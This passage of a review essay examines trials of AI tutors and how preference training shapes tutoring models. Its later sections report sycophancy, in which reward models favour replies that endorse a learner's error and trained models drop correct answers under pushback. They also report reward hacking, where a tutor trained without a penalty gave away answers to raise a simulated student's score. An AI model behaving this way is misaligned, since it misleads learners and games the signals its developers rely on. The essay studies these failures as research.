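Even with a perfect judge and a realistic student, a test would only show that a tutor behaves as teachers recommend, not that people learn more as a result. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* also stresses this distinction. The audit by Adak and colleagues, which covers work up to the end of August 2026, shows that few researchers have tested whether people learn more.

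| What the study did | Number of studies (out of 88) |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the quality of the teaching | 77 |
| Gave the tutor an explicit teaching policy | 62 |
| Reported an outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
| Modelled the learner's state | 20 |
| Joined that state to an action, a policy and an outcome | 9 |
| Measured human learning | 10 |
| Tested transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

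These figures are not failure rates, because research on judges or simulated students doesn't have to involve teaching anyone. But of the 62 studies whose tutors had an explicit teaching policy, only 10 checked whether people learned from it. Of the 34 that reported some outcome, 24 measured only outcomes such as success on the task, which may depend on the tutor's help, as it did for the Othello players.

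## What happened when people learned with AI tutors

AI tutors have had mixed results in trials that measured learning. Physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as they did in class, while undergraduates at the University of Maryland got lower grades when their instructors offered them one. Both trials compared having a tutor with not having one, so neither can show whether the tutor's pacing mattered. Testing that would require changing only the pacing.

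### Practice with help, then an exam without it

In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice, then an exam without AI. One group practised without AI, another used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third used a version that gave hints and held back answers, using material that teachers had helped to prepare. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports how the AI groups compared with the group without AI.

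| | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints | 127% more | About the same |

Students with the plain chatbot evidently let it do work that they needed to do themselves. The hints avoided most of this harm, but oddly, the students who got them solved more than twice as many practice problems and learned no more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that these students may have lost interest when they realized the chatbot wouldn't give them answers. That doesn't fit well with how many problems they solved. Perhaps the hints did most of the thinking for them, in which case hints can also be too much help.

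Each chatbot used one policy on giving answers for all its students. The trial therefore shows that the policy matters, but not whether students learn more when the amount of help is tailored to each of them.

### Tutors that beat a class and a human

Gregory Kestin and colleagues ran the Harvard trial in autumn 2023 with fewer than 200 students taking an introductory physics course. Each student learned one topic in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of just listening, and another in their dorm with an AI tutor. The researchers had built the tutor for the course and scripted it carefully. According to KQED, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged.

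*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a re-analysis of the trial's public data, calls the design solid but criticizes the statistics. Every student tried both kinds of lesson, so a few strong students in one group can't explain the result. But the test came immediately after each lesson, and the medical students in Kim and colleagues' trial had lost most of their gains a month later.

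A student working alone in a dorm can reread a step or skip ahead, which is impossible in a class. This control over pace may have helped, but the students with the tutor also had one-to-one feedback and a script written for the topic, and the trial can't separate the effects of the three.

Google and Eedi tested LearnLM, Google's teaching model, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of a different AI tutor, describes the set-up. When a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. In both cases, the pupils thought they were talking to a person.

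In another group of sessions, pupils got only a prewritten hint. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, pupils' success rates on later, harder topics were 66% after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint. Because the chat opened only after a wrong answer, pupils presumably made their first attempts at these topics without help.

The supervising tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with little or no editing. The rest needed more, so the result applies to LearnLM with a supervisor. The trial compares a fixed hint with a tutor that responds to the pupil, which is more relevant to pacing than comparing a tutor with nothing. But a conversation also gives a pupil more explanation and more time on the problem than a hint does, and either could account for the 10-point difference.

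### Lower grades from a tutor that few students used

Liu, Sweet and colleagues published the Maryland trial in October 2026 as *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites for the autumn 2025 semester. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

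Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also reports that grades dropped by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, with a p-value below 0.10, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually ask for. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to college.

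About a week after the paper came out, the education professor Brendan Bartanen argued in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that many of the paper's main claims were unsupported or wrong. Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and that about 40% of those used it for just one session. Offering an assistant that most students never used should have had almost no effect.

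A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the 15% who used it, their grades must have fallen by nearly two standard deviations (0.29 / 0.15) to lower the average that much. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe when many of them opened the assistant only once.

So if the drop is real, most of it must have had other causes. Liu and colleagues say that readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university and in society. For instance, students may feel freer to use ChatGPT when their instructor introduces an official assistant. The drop may also have little to do with AI, because with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could make a noticeable difference.

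The trial is even less informative about pacing. By default, the assistant just answered students' questions. It also had a tutor mode that guided them towards an answer, but only two instructors had this mode on at the end of the term. Of the students' requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The researchers say their findings don't establish the effects of an assistant that gives more scaffolding.

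The lead researcher, Jing Liu, released a more hopeful study in the same month. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that a school district in Arizona introduced Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, to 6,000 middle school pupils. The tutor could speak several languages and draw on a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

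This study was not randomized, so pupils who chose to practise more may have been more motivated to begin with. The finding that half of the pupils reached two problems a week, a high rate for educational software, is more solid. Their teachers assigned the problems, which probably helped, whereas the Maryland students had to choose to open the assistant.

### A tutor one click away

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, is supposed to coach pupils without giving them answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, with pupils who were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and software.

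On the school district's regular maths test, pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Some had done well enough to leave the remedial sessions, which lowers the average gain. The implied gain for a pupil who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor produces similar gains, so the practice may explain the whole gain.

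The records of what pupils typed make this more plausible. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When pupils did write, most of their messages contained little that was their own.

| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to its question | 39.4% |
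| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

The short answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because Khanmigo asks many questions for which a reply like "48" is sensible. The bigger problem is that pupils sent nothing after many of their mistakes, and a tutor can't pace an explanation for someone who isn't talking to it.

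In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically shortly after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it, so having to click was apparently not what had stopped them. Khan Academy's leaders have said that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students, and the organization has since redesigned it to be more active while students practice. Khan Academy says in *Learning in the Open* that it now also gives Khanmigo information about whether a student has mastered a skill and its prerequisites, and prompts it to offer a review when needed. These changes are steps towards pacing, but the redesign reached schools after the trial had ended.

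*Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Some children were given the tutor to use on their own, while others also had an adult with them whose job was to keep them engaged, not to teach. Nearly half of the children on their own never used it, even with time set aside, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Children used it more with an adult there, but Oreopoulos and Low note that their achievement did not rise.

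### The same software with and without AI

If a school replaces worksheets with a website that includes an AI tutor, a gain could come from any part of the website. Oreopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by building two versions of a practice platform called NUMI. More than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district used it for one maths lesson in March 2026. After a mistake, the ordinary version showed a worked solution, while the AI version led the pupil through the problem step by step.

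The AI version also had a "Help me get started" button, which offered the pupil two possible first steps. One was right and the other reflected a likely misconception, so the choice was a diagnostic question as well as a hint. Pupils couldn't use the button again until they had attempted two more questions.

The researchers also varied when pupils could move on. Half had to get three questions in a row right first, while the others could move on more freely. A week later, everyone took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on one they hadn't.

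Requiring three right answers in a row is a simple form of pacing, since it gives slower pupils more practice, and it is close to what human tutors do. In the version without AI, the requirement raised the share of pupils who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but made no detectable difference to their scores a week later.

The rule made pupils complete 4.62 more questions in that exercise, but they got only 1.23 of those right. Much of the extra practice therefore produced mistakes, as it does for students who keep practising without progress. A pupil who tries enough similar questions may also get three in a row right without understanding them, so the same streak is stronger evidence of understanding when it comes at the start. A model that moves on after three right answers should therefore also consider how many wrong answers came first.

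The AI version added about 1.6 minutes to the first exercise, and pupils completed about one question fewer. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get their next attempt right. Among pupils who needed three in a row, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the question that matched the first exercise. That result was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on the matching question from the unpractised topic.

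Three points is a small gain, but it came after a single lesson and was beyond what the platform's existing videos, practice and worked solutions provided. The researchers see the gain as a sign that AI helps more when pupils have a reason to use it. They can't tell how much of it came from adjusting to individual pupils, because the AI version also gave pupils more explanation than a worked solution does.

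### Choosing the next problem for each student

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial most relevant to pacing. The researchers taught a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half the students, chosen at random, got the practice problems in each of the ten modules in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels.

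The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each student, as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing does. The older method would have been a bad fit here, because students rarely get a program right on the first try, often just because of a typing mistake. It would have concluded that they never learn anything. Chung and colleagues instead estimate three things about each student: how well they do at the start of a module, how well they could do after all its problems, and how fast they learn. The algorithm works in a loop:

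1. It starts with many possible descriptions of the student, each with its own probability. A prediction from a survey and the student's earlier work sets these probabilities.
2. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productive their conversation with the chatbot was. Asking what a line of code does counts as productive, and asking for the answer doesn't.
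3. The algorithm raises the probability of the descriptions that fit this evidence and lowers the others.
4. It simulates many possible sequences of upcoming problems, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and sets the first problem in it.

At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without devices. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.156 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed sequence, which would put the average adaptive-sequence student ahead of about 56% of the fixed-sequence group. Chung and colleagues say this may be equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, but warn that such conversions vary between subjects. The true effect could plausibly be from about 0.02 to 0.30 standard deviations.

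The benefit went almost entirely to beginners, who gained 0.215 standard deviations, compared with 0.008 for students who already knew some Python. A fixed sequence usually suits someone in the middle of the class, so it makes sense that beginners would gain most from leaving it. According to The Hechinger Report, all the students had volunteered and could earn a certificate that counted towards college applications. Less motivated students might have responded differently.

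The two groups completed almost the same number of problems. The group with the adaptive sequence spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, and Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement. They acknowledge that they didn't assign engagement at random, so something else could have raised both engagement and exam scores.

The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, so a fixed sequence of harder problems might have worked just as well. To check this, the researchers looked at an earlier pilot study in which they had assigned difficulty at random, and found no significant effect of difficulty on exam scores. But the analysis had only 28 students, and the estimated effect was large and positive (0.42 standard deviations) but too uncertain to rule out much.

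The pilot results provide a better argument against this explanation. In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help only students who already knew some Python, whereas in the main trial the beginners gained. If harder problems were the whole explanation, the same students should have benefited both times.

The trial is good evidence that choosing problems for each student can help. But it tested adjusting the difficulty of practice problems over months, and the chatbot worked the same way for everyone. It doesn't show whether someone who asks about a screening test would learn more if the model used their replies to choose the size of each step in its explanation.

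### Why the results differ

One reason is that a tutor is likely to look better when compared with a class where all students have to go at the same speed than with software that already gives each student practice and feedback. The test matters too, since Harvard students took theirs right after the lesson and NUMI's pupils took theirs a week later. Maryland used final grades, which usually include homework that students in either group could have done with ChatGPT.

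The trials also differ in who had to start the tutoring.

| Tutor | Compared with | Who started the tutoring | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot, Turkey | Practice without AI | The student | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with hints, Turkey | Practice without AI | The student | About the same |
| Assistant, Maryland | The same courses without it | The student | 0.37 standard deviations lower |
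| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Usual remedial sessions | Mostly the student | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations higher over a year |
| NUMI with three in a row | The same platform without AI | Mostly the software, after a mistake | About 3 points higher on one question |
| LearnLM, UK | Human tutors | The software, after a mistake | 66% correct, against 61% |
| Scripted tutor, Harvard | An active-learning class | The lesson | About twice the learning |

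The AI tutors did better in trials where students didn't have to decide to ask for help, as one would expect, since students rarely ask human tutors substantial questions. But there are only a few trials, and they differ in many other ways. Khan Academy also found that having a chat window open by itself is not enough.

Someone who asks a general chat model why a positive test is usually a false alarm has already started the conversation and wants to know something, unlike a pupil in a compulsory remedial session. The model still can't assume that they will answer its questions.

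### An experiment that would isolate pacing

To test pacing alone, researchers would need two groups with the same model, the same content and the same amount of help. In one group, the model would pace the explanation to each learner. In the other, each learner would get the pacing that had suited a partner in the first group, which psychologists call a yoked control.

Suppose Ana and Ben both want to understand the screening test. The model teaches Ana first. She counts the 89 false alarms right away, so the model gives no hints and goes straight to the comparison with the hospital ward. The researchers save the model's decisions about the size and order of the steps, how much help to give and when to move on.

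Ben then gets Ana's pacing. He says that nobody healthy can test positive. The model tells him this is wrong and that there are 89 false alarms, but gives no hints and moves on to the ward, because that is what it did with Ana. In another pair, the slower learner goes first, and a partner who understands immediately has to sit through five small steps.

Across all the pairs, both groups get the same number of steps, hints and checks. This avoids the problem with the Taipei trial, because neither group gets harder material on average. The groups differ only in whether the pacing fits the person.

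The model must still answer Ben's questions and correct his mistakes. If it replied to him with the words it had written for Ana, the conversation would make no sense, and the experiment would only show that people learn badly from a tutor that ignores them. Correcting Ben adapts his lesson to him a little, so the experiment would slightly underestimate the value of pacing.

How the researchers pair people determines what they measure. If they pair people at random, an epidemiologist may get the pacing of someone who has never heard of a false positive, so the result includes the benefit of starting at the right level. If they pair people with similar scores on a test before the lesson, the result shows what the model gains by adjusting as it goes. Both would be worth doing, because a model could get the first benefit by asking one good question at the start, which is much easier than continually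 estimating what the person understands.

A third group should get the best fixed explanation that experienced teachers can write. Without this group, the paced group might do better only because badly fitting pacing harmed the group it was compared with. VanLehn's finding that simple step-by-step programs did nearly as well as human tutors suggests that a good fixed explanation would be hard to beat.

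Everyone would take a test without help the next day and again a month later. The test would include the question where 100 people in 1,000 are ill and one about faulty tax returns. The researchers should also try to test the people who left early. Ben may well give up halfway, and counting only those who finish would miss one of the main ways bad pacing does harm.

Such an experiment needs a lot of people, because the effect is probably small. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, the usual formula gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level:

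learners per group ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.15, about the size that Chung and colleagues found, would take roughly 700 people in each group. A test before the lesson could halve that number if its scores correlate with the later scores at about .7. A company with a popular chat product could easily find that many learners. Getting them to come back for a test a month later would be harder, and the company would have to tell them beforehand that some of them will get a lesson paced for someone else.

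## Why user approval is a poor measure of understanding

Asking people whether they liked an explanation is much easier than bringing them back for a test a month later. A chat product can collect a thumbs-up in seconds, on any subject, from any user. But a model that learns from this approval may explain when it should check whether the person understands.

### How a preference becomes a habit

Developers still rely on preference training, which pushes a model towards the replies that raters choose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how annotators for a recent language model scored replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities and compared them with a reference reply. One quality was clarity, defined as being well organized and easy to follow. An annotator can judge a reply's clarity without knowing whether any learner followed it.

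Raters also tend to judge a single reply as soon as they have read it. Macina and colleagues point out that the value of a question may become clear only several turns later, so this kind of rating penalizes a tutor for asking one. Suppose the model asks who might test positive besides the people who are ill. The question would be useful if the learner answered "nobody", because that would show they had overlooked false positives, but the rater never sees the answer.

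A full explanation contains the answer and reads smoothly, so it may seem more helpful to users than a question that leaves them with work to do. If it does, training on their approval will make the model explain more and check understanding less, regardless of how much they retain.

The invented figures below show how this could happen with two replies to the learner who thinks a positive test means a 90% chance of illness. The transfer question is the one where 100 people in 1,000 are ill.

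| Reply | Raters who prefer it | Learners who later get the transfer question right |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the whole calculation | 70% | 30% |
| Asks about the 1,000 people | 30% | 50% |

A reward model turns the raters' choices into scores. In the most common method, the scores *r* of two replies A and B satisfy

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A 70% preference gives the explanation a lead of about 0.85. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out what an ideal training run would then do with the scores:

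new share of a reply ∝ old share · e^(*β* · *r*)

The number *β* is the strength of the training. If the model initially gave each reply half the time, it explains 70% of the time after training with *β* = 1 and 93% of the time with *β* = 3. The share of learners who get the transfer question right falls from 40% before training to 36% with *β* = 1 and 31% with *β* = 3. Strong training turns a moderate preference among raters into something the model does almost every time, even though every rater gave an honest opinion.

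The same arithmetic applies in reverse. If 70% of raters preferred the question, strong training would produce a tutor that nearly always asked it, even of a nurse who had only forgotten the formula. So it matters whether people really do prefer to be told.

### Learning more but feeling it less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They split the students at random into two groups for two classes late in the semester. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture while the other tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, on fluids. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions, so the main difference was whether students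 tried the problems first.

At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. After the active classes, they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after the lectures but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher. The difference in scores would put the average student from an active class ahead of about 68% of those who had the lecture.

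Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow, and 14 spoke of frustration or confusion in the active class. Students also felt they had learned more when they thought the instructor was effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organized and smooth. Those who knew more physics beforehand judged their own learning more accurately. Ratings are therefore probably less reliable from beginners, who most need a tutor that checks what they understand.

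Other studies of active teaching partly support this. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared a hands-on statistics workshop with one in which students were only told about the experiment. Students in the hands-on version showed more knowledge but did not give better evaluations, though only 39 students filled in the questionnaire. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

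Medical students felt the opposite in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, rating the active sessions higher on every question, including how much they had learned. They already had degrees and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. In the later Harvard trial of an AI tutor, run by one of the same physicists, students also learned more and felt more engaged. So although people often mistake effort for a lack of progress, a good tutor can evidently be both demanding and popular.

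### The questions that models don't ask

If preference training discourages questions, models that have had it should ask fewer than people do. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people using 300 typed conversations. A third were English lessons, the closest to tutoring, and the rest were emotional support or requests for donations. At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of the message. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than the expert's to establish common ground by clarifying what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question or acknowledging what they said.

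| Share of the teacher's messages | Human teachers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Acknowledgments | 16.6% | 5.7% |

In these lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as teachers did, but seldom at the same points (a kappa of 0.17 for when to ask). It almost never checked what a student meant.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it on the emotional support conversations throughout training. Learning from example answers had no detectable effect, but as preference training continued, the model became less and less like people in when it chose to ask or acknowledge. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

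However, a language model supplied those preferences, so they aren't direct evidence of what people like. Models trained on human ratings are more relevant. Preference training made the three behaviours 7% to 12% rarer in these models, depending on the method, and reduced their agreement with people about when to use them by about 40%.

A follow-up paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification three times as often as the models did, and made about 16 times as many follow-up requests. Some of this gap is natural, since the user is the one who wants something, but when a person played the assistant, users made only 1.7 times as many follow-up requests as the assistant. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with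 5% for people playing the assistant.

The researchers also built a test of 1,740 opening requests, some clear and some that needed a question. Models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and o3-mini handled 96% of the clear requests properly but asked the right kind of question for only about 2% of the others.

Those models are now old, and assistants have started to ask more questions, which users seem to like. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement they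 had been given, such as installation within a week.

So people don't dislike all questions. Saying what you want from a lock is easy, and no answer is wrong, but working out how many of 990 healthy people will test positive takes effort and may show that you haven't understood. That is closer to what the physics students disliked. A model trained on approval might therefore learn to ask "Have you studied statistics before?" but avoid the question that would expose the mistake. The experiment also suggests that a learner who feels understood may examine the explanation less carefully.

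### Agreeing with the learner's mistake

A tutor judged by approval can also be rewarded for leaving a mistake uncorrected. Shapira and colleagues gave several publicly available reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average.

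The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, which is a simple way of optimizing for approval. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement with the error on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and to more corrections on the rest. Optimizing for approval therefore makes a tutor more honest on most questions but less honest on a large minority.

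Some of the bias may come from kindness, because raters like a reply that supports the user. Raters may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. They haven't tested this, but it seems likely for our learner, because someone who is sure the chance is 90% has reason to mark "9%" as an error.

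In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), was too flattering to be reliable.

Preference training isn't the only cause, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from before, during and after the training that turns them into assistants. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their correct answers. Every version with further training gave them up more often. This began when the models learned from example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then made it worse in one family of models and better in another.

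The further training also made models much more confident in their answers, but changed their accuracy on most of the tests by only a few points. Such a model may confidently state a wrong answer and still abandon a right one when a learner objects. When the learner suggested an alternative, as in "I think the answer is B", the trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

Most of these models were small, and none reasoned before answering. Larger commercial models resist better, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still sometimes gave in when scripted students pressed them. So the problem still existed about a year ago, though it isn't clear how much of it came from ratings, because the companies don't publish their training data.

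Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief, and they work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects agreement. "Yes, 90%" would be easy to detect, but "you've basically got it" would be harder.

### What approval is good for

People who rate a reply can tell whether it was confusing, condescending or much too long, which a test score leaves out. Developers also need people's opinions to catch a model that has learned to exploit its reward model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls fresh human ratings the main defence against this. The physics students' ratings closely followed clarity, which is good evidence that ratings reflect it. It is less certain that clarity improves learning. Deslauriers and colleagues cite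 an experiment in which people who watched a hesitant, disorganized lecturer expected to remember less than people who watched a fluent one, but remembered just as much.

A stronger defence of user approval is that a tutor can't teach people who stop using it, so developers can't ignore whether people enjoy a lesson. No More Marking's *Can LLMs be personal tutors?* notes that online courses had very high drop-out rates even before the pandemic, and many of the children who got an AI reading tutor never opened it.

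Counting how many people finish an explanation or come back for another measures abandonment directly. But the count can mislead, because people may happily return to a tutor that does their work for them, like the plain chatbot that left Turkish students worse off in their exam.

It might also help to ask for ratings later. A learner who gave an explanation five stars might lower the rating to three after wrongly answering "90%" to the transfer question an hour later. None of these studies tested this. The physics students rated each class before taking the test, so nobody knows whether seeing their scores would have changed their ratings.

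The closest evidence comes from another physics course, where the instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start about why effort can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. The course had no comparison group, and a student who thinks better of active learning may still be a poor judge of a particular lesson. Still, telling learners why the tutor asks questions takes almost no time.

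If learners have to take a test before their ratings are worth much, a developer might as well train the model directly on the test scores. Ratings would still be a good way to choose between two explanations that leave learners equally able to answer the transfer question, for example when one took five minutes and the other took twenty and made people feel stupid.

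## Training a model on what the learner can do afterwards

Training a model on test scores means letting it teach, testing the learner, and reinforcing whatever led to good results. The main obstacle is the number of tests. In 2026, Macina and colleagues developed EDUARDO, a method for training tutors. A typical run needs about 25,600 conversations, with 16 attempts at a test after each one, all within half a day. No developer could find people willing to do that, so researchers use substitutes that are quicker to collect.

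The table lists the possible signals by how closely they measure learning, from least to most. A tutor can score well on any of them without teaching anyone.

| Training signal | How a tutor can score well without teaching |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the teaching, by experts or by a model | Behave like a good tutor whether or not it helps |
| Predicted chance that the learner's next answer is right | Ask easier questions |
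| A simulated student's success after the lesson | Give the student something to copy |
| Real learners' results | Lose the people who would have failed |

### Ratings of the teaching

Google trained its LearnLM teaching models partly on ratings. *LearnLM* (2024) explains that good tutoring varies too much between subjects, ages and cultures for a single definition, so the LearnLM Team began each training conversation with an instruction describing the teaching it wanted. Raters marked how closely each reply followed the instruction, and a reward model learned to predict their marks.

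To evaluate LearnLM, education experts played learners in conversations with it and other models, and a second group of experts read the transcripts. The second group preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on. The experts who had played the learners had no clear preference, and one complained that LearnLM was "too reticent" with answers that the student plainly needed. Nobody in the evaluation was trying to learn the subject, and the team says it is unclear how well such ratings translate into learning.

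A tutor told to ask guiding questions can comply by answering every message with "What do you think happens to the healthy people?" The question is good the first time, but by the fourth the learner is stuck.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the rater. It scored whole conversations with a simulated student on eight qualities, including accuracy, guidance and emotional support, but the student never took a test afterwards. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100 and lengthened the conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. After some other changes, the researchers reduced the reward for conversations that took more rounds than the shortest complete one on the same problem. The average length then fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and the score rose slightly, which suggests that the extra rounds had added very little to the score.

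In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL to the model it started from about two times in three, counting a tie as half. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL.

### The learner's next answer

Another approach is to reward a tutor when the learner is likely to get the next question right. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected several possible tutor replies for each point in a set of maths conversations. They scored each reply by averaging the predicted chance that the student would then answer correctly and GPT-4o's rating of the teaching. The prediction came from a model that estimates the student's knowledge from the conversation. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

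The predicted chance of a correct answer rose from 47% to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's own replies. The improvement came mainly from easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o's reply gave the student the cost of half a dozen ($25) and the profit on it ($5), then ended with a question about Chloe's total profit. The trained model's question was "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

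This can be sensible, because a struggling student may need a smaller step. Two university students who rated 50 points in the conversations also preferred the trained model's replies. But they hardly agreed on which replies would lead to a correct answer (.06, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). No real learners took part.

The reward also discourages comprehension checks. Suppose a tutor can ask how many of the 990 healthy people will test positive, or what 9 + 89 is. With invented but plausible figures, the scores might be:

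| Question | Chance of a correct answer | Rating of the teaching | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many healthy people will test positive? | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| What is 9 + 89? | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

A tutor trained to avoid wrong answers from learners will tend to ask an addition question that almost anyone can answer, rather than a good diagnostic question that some people will get wrong.

### A test with the answer in view

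Testing the learner after the lesson comes closer to measuring what matters. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used a method called TutorRL to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor another small model in mathematics. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the same problem several more times with the whole conversation in view. Judge models rejected the conversation if the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful.

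reward = share of correct attempts − *λ* (if any judge rejects the conversation)

The penalty *λ* sets how much a rejection costs. The table shows how the tutor behaved on new problems after training with different penalties.

| Training | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| *λ* = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
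| *λ* = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| *λ* = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| *λ* = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer, sometimes thinly disguised as a question such as "2+3=?" This was the best strategy because the student could read the answer during the test.

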